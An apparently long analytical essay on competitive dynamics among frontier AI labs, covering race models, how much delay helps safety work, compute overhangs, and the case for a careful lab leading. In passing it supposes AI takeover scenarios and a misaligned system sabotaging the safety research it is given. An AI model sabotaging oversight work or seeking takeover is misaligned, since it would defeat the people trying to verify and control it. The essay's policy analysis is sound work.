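An extra lab changes the outcome only if it finishes in the top two. Suppose a third lab joins two labs that have full enmity and capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the results. Its last column extends the model to a careful newcomer, with an enmity of 0.5 because it minds losing to a safe rival less than the others do.

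| Newcomer's capability | Newcomer's rank | Disaster, ordinary newcomer | Disaster, careful newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | – | 80% | 80% |
| 0.30 | third | 80% | 80% |
| 0.50 | second | 90% | 80% |
| 0.70 | first | 90% | 90% |
| 0.95 | first | 65% | 65% |

A careful newcomer makes the race safer if it is in second place, because the leader doesn't need to cut its safety as far to hold off a rival that is less willing to take risks. But if the careful lab is narrowly ahead, its own low enmity doesn't make the race safer, because the enmity of the lab behind it determines how much safety it can keep without losing its lead. A newcomer that takes the lead makes the race safer only if it leads by more than the old leader did.

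Reading the table in reverse shows what happens if a lab withdraws. The race becomes safer if the lab that leaves was narrowly ahead, and more dangerous if it was far ahead.

A careful lab might also have better safety methods that don't slow it down, and these could make up for the extra competition if they were good enough. If a fourth lab joins three others, with capabilities between 0 and 1 and full enmity, the chance of a good outcome falls from 25% to 20%. The newcomer wins a quarter of the time, so to bring the overall chance back to 25%, its methods would have to raise the chance of a good outcome when it wins from 20% to 40%.

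| Labs already racing | Good outcome before | Good outcome after an ordinary lab joins | Newcomer's chance of winning | Extra safety needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 33% | 25 points |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20 points |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | 20% | 17 points |

Labs with similar compute and methods would be much closer in capability. If their capabilities fell within a range of 0.2 instead of 1, the chance of disaster would be 95% with three labs and 96% with four. A careful fourth lab would then need to be only 4 points safer to break even. In a close race, one more lab adds little risk, but only because the risk is already so high. This may apply if the leading labs are only a month or two apart.

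### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* start with given capabilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while resources put into safety lower the risk of what the paper calls doom. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

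The earlier estimate showed that closing a lab would cause no delay if rivals took over all its chips and staff. In this model, however, the remaining firms would devote a smaller share of those resources to speed, so the closure would still cause some delay and make the outcome safer.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI. Above it, they expect to lose from it but still race. A simplified payoff for each firm shows how this can happen:

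> expected payoff = (chance of no doom × prize ÷ number of firms) − (chance of doom × loss from doom)

Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 and doom is a loss of 50. With two firms and a 20% chance of doom, each firm expects to gain 40 − 10 = 30. With five firms and a 45% chance, each expects 11 − 22.5 = −11.5, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm leaves and the other four still have a 40% chance of causing doom, the firm that left expects −20, which is worse than the −11.5 it would expect if it stayed.

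Dziuda gives much the same reasoning in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* has a more extreme version, in which the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. As a result, even a much worse catastrophe wouldn't deter anyone.

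Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above that number, more resources raise the risk. A limit on chips could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe if only a few firms were competing.

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. But a private lab that needs investors and customers may struggle to persuade its rivals that it will accept second place. A government project that put safety first could also slow rivals, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project helps only in some circumstances.

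### Labs that each keep their own chips

The fixed pool suits a case in which labs bid for the same chips and researchers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) instead assumes that each lab has its own compute, which doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. If labs move more slowly, safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive.

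The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab in the race accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard across the industry by at least

> *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. A rule that bound every lab would require only 0.25%, because nobody could gain on anyone else. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates.

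| Case | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, one of which holds back | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | about 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

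These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. When he started from a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowered it to about 4%.

In this model, removing one of three labs delays transformative AI by almost ten months, compared with two or three months in the earlier calculation, where a lab's chips or staff sit idle. The delay is longer because the two remaining labs respond by spending much less on research. So the date can depend heavily on the number of competitors even though chips arrive on a fixed schedule.

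The fourth row is the closest to a careful lab that stays in business but stops advancing the frontier. Holding back in this way achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, while the lab's rivals finish only about two months later. About four fifths of the fall in total hazard comes from the careful lab's own models, because Gan assumes that each of the three labs contributes a third of the danger when they move at the same speed. If the danger came only from whichever lab finished first, holding back would reduce the risk much less.

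Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. Gan finds that a small act of restraint by one lab slows the others only if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps if it doesn't win, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much. In Gan's example it is worth exactly three times as much, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much, and if it is worth less, the others speed up. The optimistic claim about commitments is therefore less secure in a field with several strong labs.

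Safety improvements can also lead labs to race faster. In Gan's calculations, if safety research became 25% more productive for everyone, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but only to 66% once they sped up. Faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of such gains. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* describes a stronger effect in a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging firms to deploy immature systems sooner. A careful lab whose safety methods spread to its rivals may therefore do less good than it would if labs didn't speed up in response.

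In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication is delayed, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read the results, so we can't expect the full effect.

### The most reckless competitor

The labs in these models have the same attitude to risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets their attitudes differ. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the least restricted technology determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone.

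If the most reckless lab sets the risk for everyone, a more careful lab has no reason to stay careful, because its restrictions weaken it without reducing the risk. In equilibrium, every lab therefore chooses the same level of restrictions, which depends only on the most reckless lab's preferences, and it makes no difference to safety which lab wins.

Polborn also finds that two competitors can be worse than three or more. His condition for a stable level of restrictions implies that a lab's temptation to loosen them a little is proportional to

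> *π* × (*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* × (*N* + *π*))

where *π* is now the value of winning to the most reckless lab, if the loss from a catastrophe is 1. Suppose *π* is 0.1. With two labs, the expression is 0.024, and a careful third lab lowers it to 0.022. The newcomer helps slightly, because a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players. But two labs are the worst case only if *π* is below 1. A lab that values victory more than it fears catastrophe becomes more reckless when a third competitor appears.

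Adding or removing a careful lab makes little difference in this model. The outcome changes much more when the most reckless lab leaves or changes its mind.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In Polborn's model, the players choose once, at the same time. Real labs can watch one another and change course, which gives a careful lab more influence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. The firms share safety knowledge, which grows at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the level this knowledge can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

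If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and keeping a safe pace is not. If the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This contradicts the claim that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on a race. The size matters here because a pause reduces the danger. Safety catches up during the pause, and the rival has its own reasons to hold back.

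We can compare racing with pacing for two firms that start level, with safety just keeping up. Pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together when

> effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow 4% a year and safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, the firms do better jointly by pacing once racing carries a hazard of 2% a year. They might still race, since each firm might gain by racing if it expects the other to race.

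Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, but they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society, as a careful lab would. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide a new model for longer before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops can't start again. The paper begins with remarks from January 2026 by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and by Amodei, who both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. In the model, when the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if its rival stops. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop before the danger gets much worse. If firms take a long time to detect that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until a disaster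 happens.

Doubt about a rival has a similar effect. In a version of the model where some firms would never stop, a firm that thinks its rival is probably one of them keeps racing, and so does the rival. Two firms that are willing to stop usually do if they trust each other enough. A careful lab could therefore help by making its willingness to stop believable and its decision to stop easy to verify, but it can't do either by racing exactly as its rivals do.

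### Which assumptions matter most

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a single winner, which makes a small lead very valuable and means that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing together could become the only equilibrium. But in Polborn's model, every lab can cause a catastrophe and labs still act recklessly, because a lab that has fallen behind in strength can catch up without adding to the risk. So dropping the single-winner assumption may make restraint easier or harder, depending on what a lab can achieve by holding back.

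The value of a large lead also depends on which labs can cause a disaster. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a country with a bigger lead has less incentive to race. The margin plays a similar role in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the labs left behind may become more dangerous. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, players who fell behind chose unsafe development over safe development more often. This added danger matters little if only the winner can cause a disaster, but a great deal if any lab can. A game lasting a handful of rounds is weak evidence about companies, but it tests a response that the other models assume.

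The assumption that safety work slows a lab down is only partly true. Testing and monitoring take time and chips, but customers also want models that follow instructions, so some safety work helps a lab compete. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, labs would keep precautions that don't slow them down even in the closest race. Competition would make them cut back only on precautions that do, such as delaying a release.

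Regulation could change the results more than adding or removing any one lab. Suppose the law required every team in *Racing to the Precipice* to have a safety level of at least 0.5, and inspectors could enforce it. The second team could not go lower, so the leader could choose 0.5 plus its lead in capability, up to 1, and still win. At full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 21% with two teams and from 83% to 34% with five. Forethought similarly argues that merging AI projects may reduce racing less than expected if the separate projects would have been well regulated anyway.

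The current American arrangement is much weaker than such a law. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the audits could make the labs somewhat safer but would barely reduce what each lab stands to gain from moving faster.

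## What extra months are worth to safety work

In several of these models, a slower race is safer because safety knowledge grows over time. In practice it grows only if people work on it, so whether a later date for transformative AI or a longer lead for one lab improves safety depends on how people use the extra time.

Delay also has a downside that the formula for a lab's impact leaves out. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. We therefore need to know roughly how much an extra month improves safety, which depends on when it comes and what work remains.

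### When safety work does most good

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when an hour of work on a distant threat to humanity's future is most useful. One reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that they chose the wrong part of the problem, that others would have solved their part anyway, or that later tools make it easy.

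Other kinds of work do more good the earlier they happen. A change of direction saves more wasted effort if it comes early, and training gives people more years to use what they learn. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of other people's work later. Some research also needs a long series of stages that have to be done in order. Ord concluded that people should first build general resources such as skills, money and influence, and leave most technical work for later decades. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

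That advice assumed plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. An investment that returns 3% a year doubles in about 23 years but grows only 9% in three years. If transformative AI is now a few years away, there is little time for investments to grow or for recruits to bring in others, and researchers have a much clearer view of the systems they need to make safe. Ord's reasoning therefore favours technical work today.

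Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to start technical work early even if AI is probably far off. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each person's work matters more. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. An extra year of one researcher's work then raises that chance ten times as much if the problem will get 100 researcher-years in total as it would if the total were 1,000.

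Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work on two scenarios, AI within 20 years and AI in the 50 years after that. The median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done in 2015 was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that late AI would receive ten times as much safety work in total. Multiplying these gives

> 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

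so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable. The answer changes if today's work matters mainly because it attracts more work later. People had already done about three times as much on late AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, and work on late AI comes out about 50% more valuable.

The colleagues' guesses varied enough that replacing one person's with another's could reverse the result. But early AI, which in 2015 meant AI by 2035, now looks much more likely than they thought. If we assume it is only as likely as late AI and keep their other guesses, the two results become 15 and 3, and both favour preparing for early AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* similarly concluded that funders should probably spend more of their money straight away.

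### Work that has to happen in sequence

Suppose a safety project consists of five experiments. Each takes two months and needs the result of the one before. The project takes ten months whether the lab has ten researchers or a thousand, so a lab that has only eight months can't finish it in time by hiring more people.

Other work is easy to divide. Ten times as many people can test a model's behaviour in 10,000 situations in about a tenth of the time. Suppose the lab also has 600 person-months of work like this, which separate staff can do alongside the experiments:

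| Staff on the divisible work | Time for the divisible work | Time for everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 months | 30 months |
| 60 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 600 | 1 month | 10 months |

Up to 60 people, more staff can make up for less time. Beyond that, only more time helps.

In this example, a ninth month is useless unless the lab also gets a tenth. In real projects, the benefit of extra time grows more gradually, because nobody knows in advance how many experiments they need. If every number from one to ten is equally likely, each extra two months raises the chance of finishing by 10 percentage points.

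Many people can share much of the work of observing today's models. Research that needs new concepts is harder to divide, because people often can't ask the later questions until someone has answered the earlier ones. Strong researchers also tend to start separate lines of work instead of speeding up one another's. If every promising line takes ten years, starting more of them improves the odds that one succeeds, but the answer still takes ten years.

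It is unclear how much AI safety work must be done in sequence. Ord was less sure about sequential work than about his other considerations, and noted that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most. Mathematics has longer examples, such as the 37 years between Riemann's plan for proving the prime number theorem and its proof.

Better tools can sometimes let people do sequential work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. In another example, a hypothetical one, engineers need several rounds of changes and tests to improve a factory that makes robots, but an accurate simulator would let them run many of the tests at once.

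The five experiments could work the same way if each had only two possible results and the lab could plan for both. It could run the first experiment and every possible follow-up at the same time, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 experiments in all, and finish in two months. But this fails if the results are hard to foresee, or if each experiment uses a model that the previous one produced.

### Early months and late months

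Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers had too little to study. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning about human psychology from bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that when transformative AI is close, people will know better what powerful systems look like and may have new political opportunities. Davidson once tentatively preferred an international pause starting two years later to an immediate one, though he worried that arguing about the date could make any pause less likely.

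An early pause would still have had some value. If every lab had stopped for a year in 2023 and then continued at its old pace, safety researchers would have had an extra year for training, theory and institution-building before each later model arrived. They would have spent that year working with GPT-4 and learned little from it about deceptive agents. But a long theoretical project depends more on time than on strong models. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest if progress in safety depends mainly on experiments.

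In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz expected the six-month pause that the 2023 letter called for to have very little effect on the pace of progress, but he valued it as a precedent and as groundwork for later cooperation. Amodei now asks companies and governments to coordinate on pace, which might be easier if they had done it before.

People also disagree about how much time safety work needs now. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is needed, so the slowdown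 would probably have to be international.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, links the time available to political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, an effort by the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months. The estimated risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% in the best case to 75% in the worst. The cases also differ in how hard people try, so time explains only part of this 68-percentage-point gap. Even if time explained the whole gap, each month of a ten-year slowdown would reduce the risk by less than 0.6 percentage points on average.

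The first months may be worth much more than the average. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about logarithms, each doubling of the time adds the same amount to the chance of success if the number of researchers stays constant. The table uses an invented gain of 10 points per doubling:

| Time for safety work | Chance of success | Gain per extra month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | – |
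| 1 year | 60% | 1.7 points |
| 2 years | 70% | 0.8 points |
| 4 years | 80% | 0.4 points |
| 8 years | 90% | 0.2 points |

With these numbers, Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A second year cuts the risk from 40% to 30%, but getting it down to 10% takes eight years.

The value of a month can also reverse the result of the earlier example, in which a lab decides whether to race. Racing came out slightly ahead when a month was worth 0.3 points. If a month is worth 0.8 points, bringing the date forward by two months loses 1.6 points, more than the 1.0 point gained from a better chance of a safer winner.

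### When AI does the safety research

Later months could be worth more because AI systems will be able to do more of the research. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft plan for a careful lab that is 1 to 12 months ahead. By default, the lab keeps developing its systems until they can automate both AI research and safety research. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to take over the work. Pausing later gives the lab more AI labour for safety.

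But AI also speeds up the research that makes systems more dangerous. Suppose dangerous AI is 12 months away at today's pace. The table shows how much safety work people and AI complete before it arrives, measured in months of work at today's pace. The last column shows how much more they complete if capability research stops for three months while safety research continues.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Time until dangerous AI | Safety work done | Added by a three-month pause |
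|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 12 months | 12 | 3 |
| 4× | 4× | 3 months | 12 | 12 |
| 4× | 2× | 3 months | 6 | 6 |
| 4× | 1× | 3 months | 3 | 3 |

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, just as much safety research gets done in time, and a pause adds four times as much as it would at today's pace. If safety research speeds up less, less of it gets done in time. In all three fast cases the pause doubles the total, while at today's pace it adds only a quarter.

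Safety research could easily be the slower of the two. AI does best on tasks whose answers people or programs can check, and safety arguments are often hard to check. The draft plan predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck, since a lab can't rely on research that its staff can't follow. A misaligned system might also sabotage the work. Lifland calls the companies' plans to use AI for safety research "nebulous".

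The time experiments take to run also limits the speed-up. Suppose each of the five two-month experiments consists of a month of thinking and programming and a month of running on chips. AI that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast would cut the project from ten months to five and a half, but even faster AI couldn't cut it below five.

The same limit may slow capability research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods depend on compute for experiments. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete, so a stage that would have taken one year takes two. The assumption rules out a runaway in which AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats such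 a runaway as plausible and concludes that fully automated research could produce far more advanced systems within months. If that happens, the late period, when safety researchers have the best models to study and the most AI help, might be very short unless labs slow down on purpose.

### What piles up during a delay

A common objection to pausing is that chips and methods keep improving in the meantime. When the pause ends, labs can use these accumulated improvements, called an overhang, and progress is faster than before.

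Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away and labs stop large training runs for the first 12. If they then catch up within six months to where they would have been without the pause, dangerous AI still arrives in month 24. Safety researchers get a year with today's models, but then have to rush through 18 months of progress in six. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, dangerous AI arrives in month 36 and safety researchers gain a full year.

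The size of the overhang depends on which activities stop. If only large training runs stop, the growth rates used earlier, 2.5-fold a year for chips and sixfold for methods, give a fifteenfold overhang after one year. If research on methods stops as well, the overhang is 2.5-fold. In the comments on *Against argument from overhang risk*, one reader estimated that three years of better chips would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. An equal gain from methods and an eightfold rise in spending would bring the total increase to about 32,000-fold.

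According to the post, a pause would also shrink the overhang that builds up, because chipmakers would invest less and fewer people would enter the field. Another argument in the post is that an overhang takes away valuable time only if labs use it up faster than they would have passed through the final stage anyway. If automated research would shorten that stage to a few months, an overhang could take away little more time.

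AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for examples of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly within two years, but did not quite reach the old trend. Progress in optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but for technical reasons, not because anyone had restricted it. A commenter on the piece later found signs of an overhang in the US Navy's tonnage between the world wars, and perhaps in the Italian navy's, but not in the other great powers' navies.

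AI Impacts suggests several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, after scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the ban. A ban also drives away investors and talent and reduces demand for the inputs that would otherwise pile up.

These explanations fit long, compulsory bans much better than a short pause by one lab. Investors and chipmakers won't leave the industry over a six-week pause. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run, with other research continuing, will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The overhang is also easier to use if the chips already exist. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger expansions of compute take longer to bring into use, but a lab that used its chips to serve customers during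 a pause could switch them to training much faster than it could build a data centre. The history is therefore a reason not to expect full catch-up after a long halt, but it is weak evidence about brief ones.

### Spending a lead

Suppose a careful lab would finish a transformative system in January and its nearest rival in July. If the lab spends three months of its six-month lead on safety, it finishes in April. The world then has three more months before transformative AI arrives, and the lab has spent them making the decisive system safer. This works only if no rival overtakes the lab and the system it delayed does turn out to be decisive.

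A lab can't be sure how far ahead it is, and leads among the top companies are often much shorter than six months. Suppose six months is only the median of what the lead might be, with the same pattern as in the earlier calculation of how long leads last:

| Length of the lab's pause | Average delay for the world | Chance that a rival finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 months | 11% |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 29% |
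| 6 months | 4.3 months | 50% |
| 9 months | 5.6 months | 65% |

If a rival finishes first, the extra safety work helps only if the rival uses it. *What's the short timeline plan?* asks what to advise a lab that will accept a delay of at most three months. In that time, the lab could finish one of the five experiments and get halfway through another.

The lab may also pause too soon. If it spends its three months on one model and the next one is transformative, the earlier work helps only as far as its methods carry over, and the lab has only half its lead left when it most needs the time. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Those choices may have earned trust or set an example, but they came before the period he considers most valuable for safety research. The draft plan also reserves some of the lead because the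 AI systems that take over the work will need time to proceed safely.

A leading lab that slows down sometimes loses less of its lead than it seems. If rivals make progress mainly by stealing or copying the leader's work, they slow down when the leader does. A lab also keeps its lead if it makes up the lost progress after a pause, although the world then gains no time.

Another option discussed in the plan is for the lab to stop improving its models, let rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety work that the eventual winner could use. One objection is that competitors might fail to apply that work properly, but according to the plan, this could be a self-serving argument from a lab that wants to stay ahead.

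## The case for a careful lab getting there first

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all feared what AI could do, and all set out to build it. Their reasons, and the reasons their defenders have added since, make up five arguments that depend on different assumptions:

| Argument for being at or near the front | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The first system will be safer if a careful lab builds it | The lab really is safer than its likely replacement |
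| A lead gives a lab time to spend on safety | The lead is long enough, and the lab stops to use it |
| Safety research needs the strongest models | Researchers can't get good access to them any other way |
| A successful lab can improve its competitors and the law | Rivals copy its safety practices more than its speed |
| Democracies must get there before authoritarian states | The lab's absence would put such a state ahead |

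### Three labs with the same reason to exist

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

OpenAI's founders were afraid of what Google would do with DeepMind. Their messages are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws on a lawsuit between two of them. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. In a November email, which OpenAI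 has also published, he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Another founder, Greg Brockman, hoped that OpenAI could enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. Nineteen days later, on the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and he asked Musk for approval to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. By February 2016 Musk was warning that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He also thought it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, but if both sides do that, each will race against a rival it thinks is stronger than it really is.

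To limit the damage from a race between labs, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and help. OpenAI has never used the clause. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues, who had come to distrust OpenAI's leaders, left and founded Anthropic.

The main objection is that each careful lab that entered the race added a competitor, which in most of the race models makes everyone less safe. Together, the founders' decisions produced most of today's leading labs, though each group could fairly say that it was adding only one lab to a race others had already started. If the same argument persuades every worried founder, we should judge it by what happens when they all act on it.

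### Building the safer system

The simplest argument is that somebody will build transformative AI, so it had better be somebody careful. This argument fails if the lab is wrong about how careful it is. Founders have a motive to think well of their own judgement, and outsiders can't yet measure how safe a lab's future system would be.

The earlier example, in which a lab decides whether to race, shows how much confidence this takes. There, racing gained 1.0 point from a 20-point higher chance that a lab 5 points safer would win, and lost 0.6 by bringing the date forward. Now suppose the lab has a probability *q* of being 5 points safer and is otherwise 5 points less safe. The gain becomes

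> 0.2 × (5*q* − 5(1 − *q*)) = 2*q* − 1

This exceeds 0.6 only if *q* is above 80%. On these numbers, a lab that is 70% sure it is the safer one should not race.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes a moral version of this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that a plan for careful labs to get ahead follows the same logic as openly nationalist racing: powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. Buterin prefers methods that favour people who are right, as logical argument does. Getting ahead in AI favours whoever has the most chips and talent, so a sincere but mistaken lab can do it as well as one that is right.

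Some of Anthropic's critics accept that it is the safer company. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's but calls the company's strategy deeply flawed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone just because you would do it more safely than a competitor. He is sure that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a lab can't treat the race as fixed, since it is one of the few actors that could help end it.

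### Spending a lead

A lab that is no better than its rivals at designing safe systems could still do good by finishing early and using the extra time to work on safety. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends this idea as a fallback in *Against SURA*. He prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, Plan C is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to stop together just before building superintelligence. They would use their most advanced models for alignment research and release a system at the last moment before a less careful rival caught up.

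How long the leading lab can stop depends on who is in second place. Suppose a careful lab is one month ahead of the second lab and three months ahead of the third. It has one month if the second lab keeps going, but three if the second lab is also careful and agrees to stop. A careful lab can therefore triple the time available even from second place, as long as the leader trusts it to stop.

CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of usable lead. CA23 also infers from the company's behaviour a bolder plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause for alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy very differently, but a lead of a few weeks would be a weak basis for either plan.

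People who build a lead may also not get to decide how to use it. The journalist Karen Hao reports that in 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. He proposed training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a large training run. OpenAI got its lead, then began offering customers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had made the outcome a foregone conclusion. Amodei now runs Anthropic, so no boss can overrule him in quite this way, but the company will soon have public shareholders who may not want it to give up a lead.

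Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that much of our chance of a good outcome depends on handling that failure well. But he thinks Anthropic is not following the best version of either plan. Plan C justifies having a lead at the end, but not speeding up the whole field years beforehand.

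### Working with the strongest models

Amodei's claim that today's models are a gold mine for safety research is a good reason for a careful lab to have models close to the frontier, but a weaker reason to be first. Researchers outside the leading labs can already study open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by about four months. METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic even though METR doesn't build its own models. Outsiders are less able to change how a lab trains its models or to study a model that the lab keeps secret, and both limits will matter more if companies keep their strongest systems internal.

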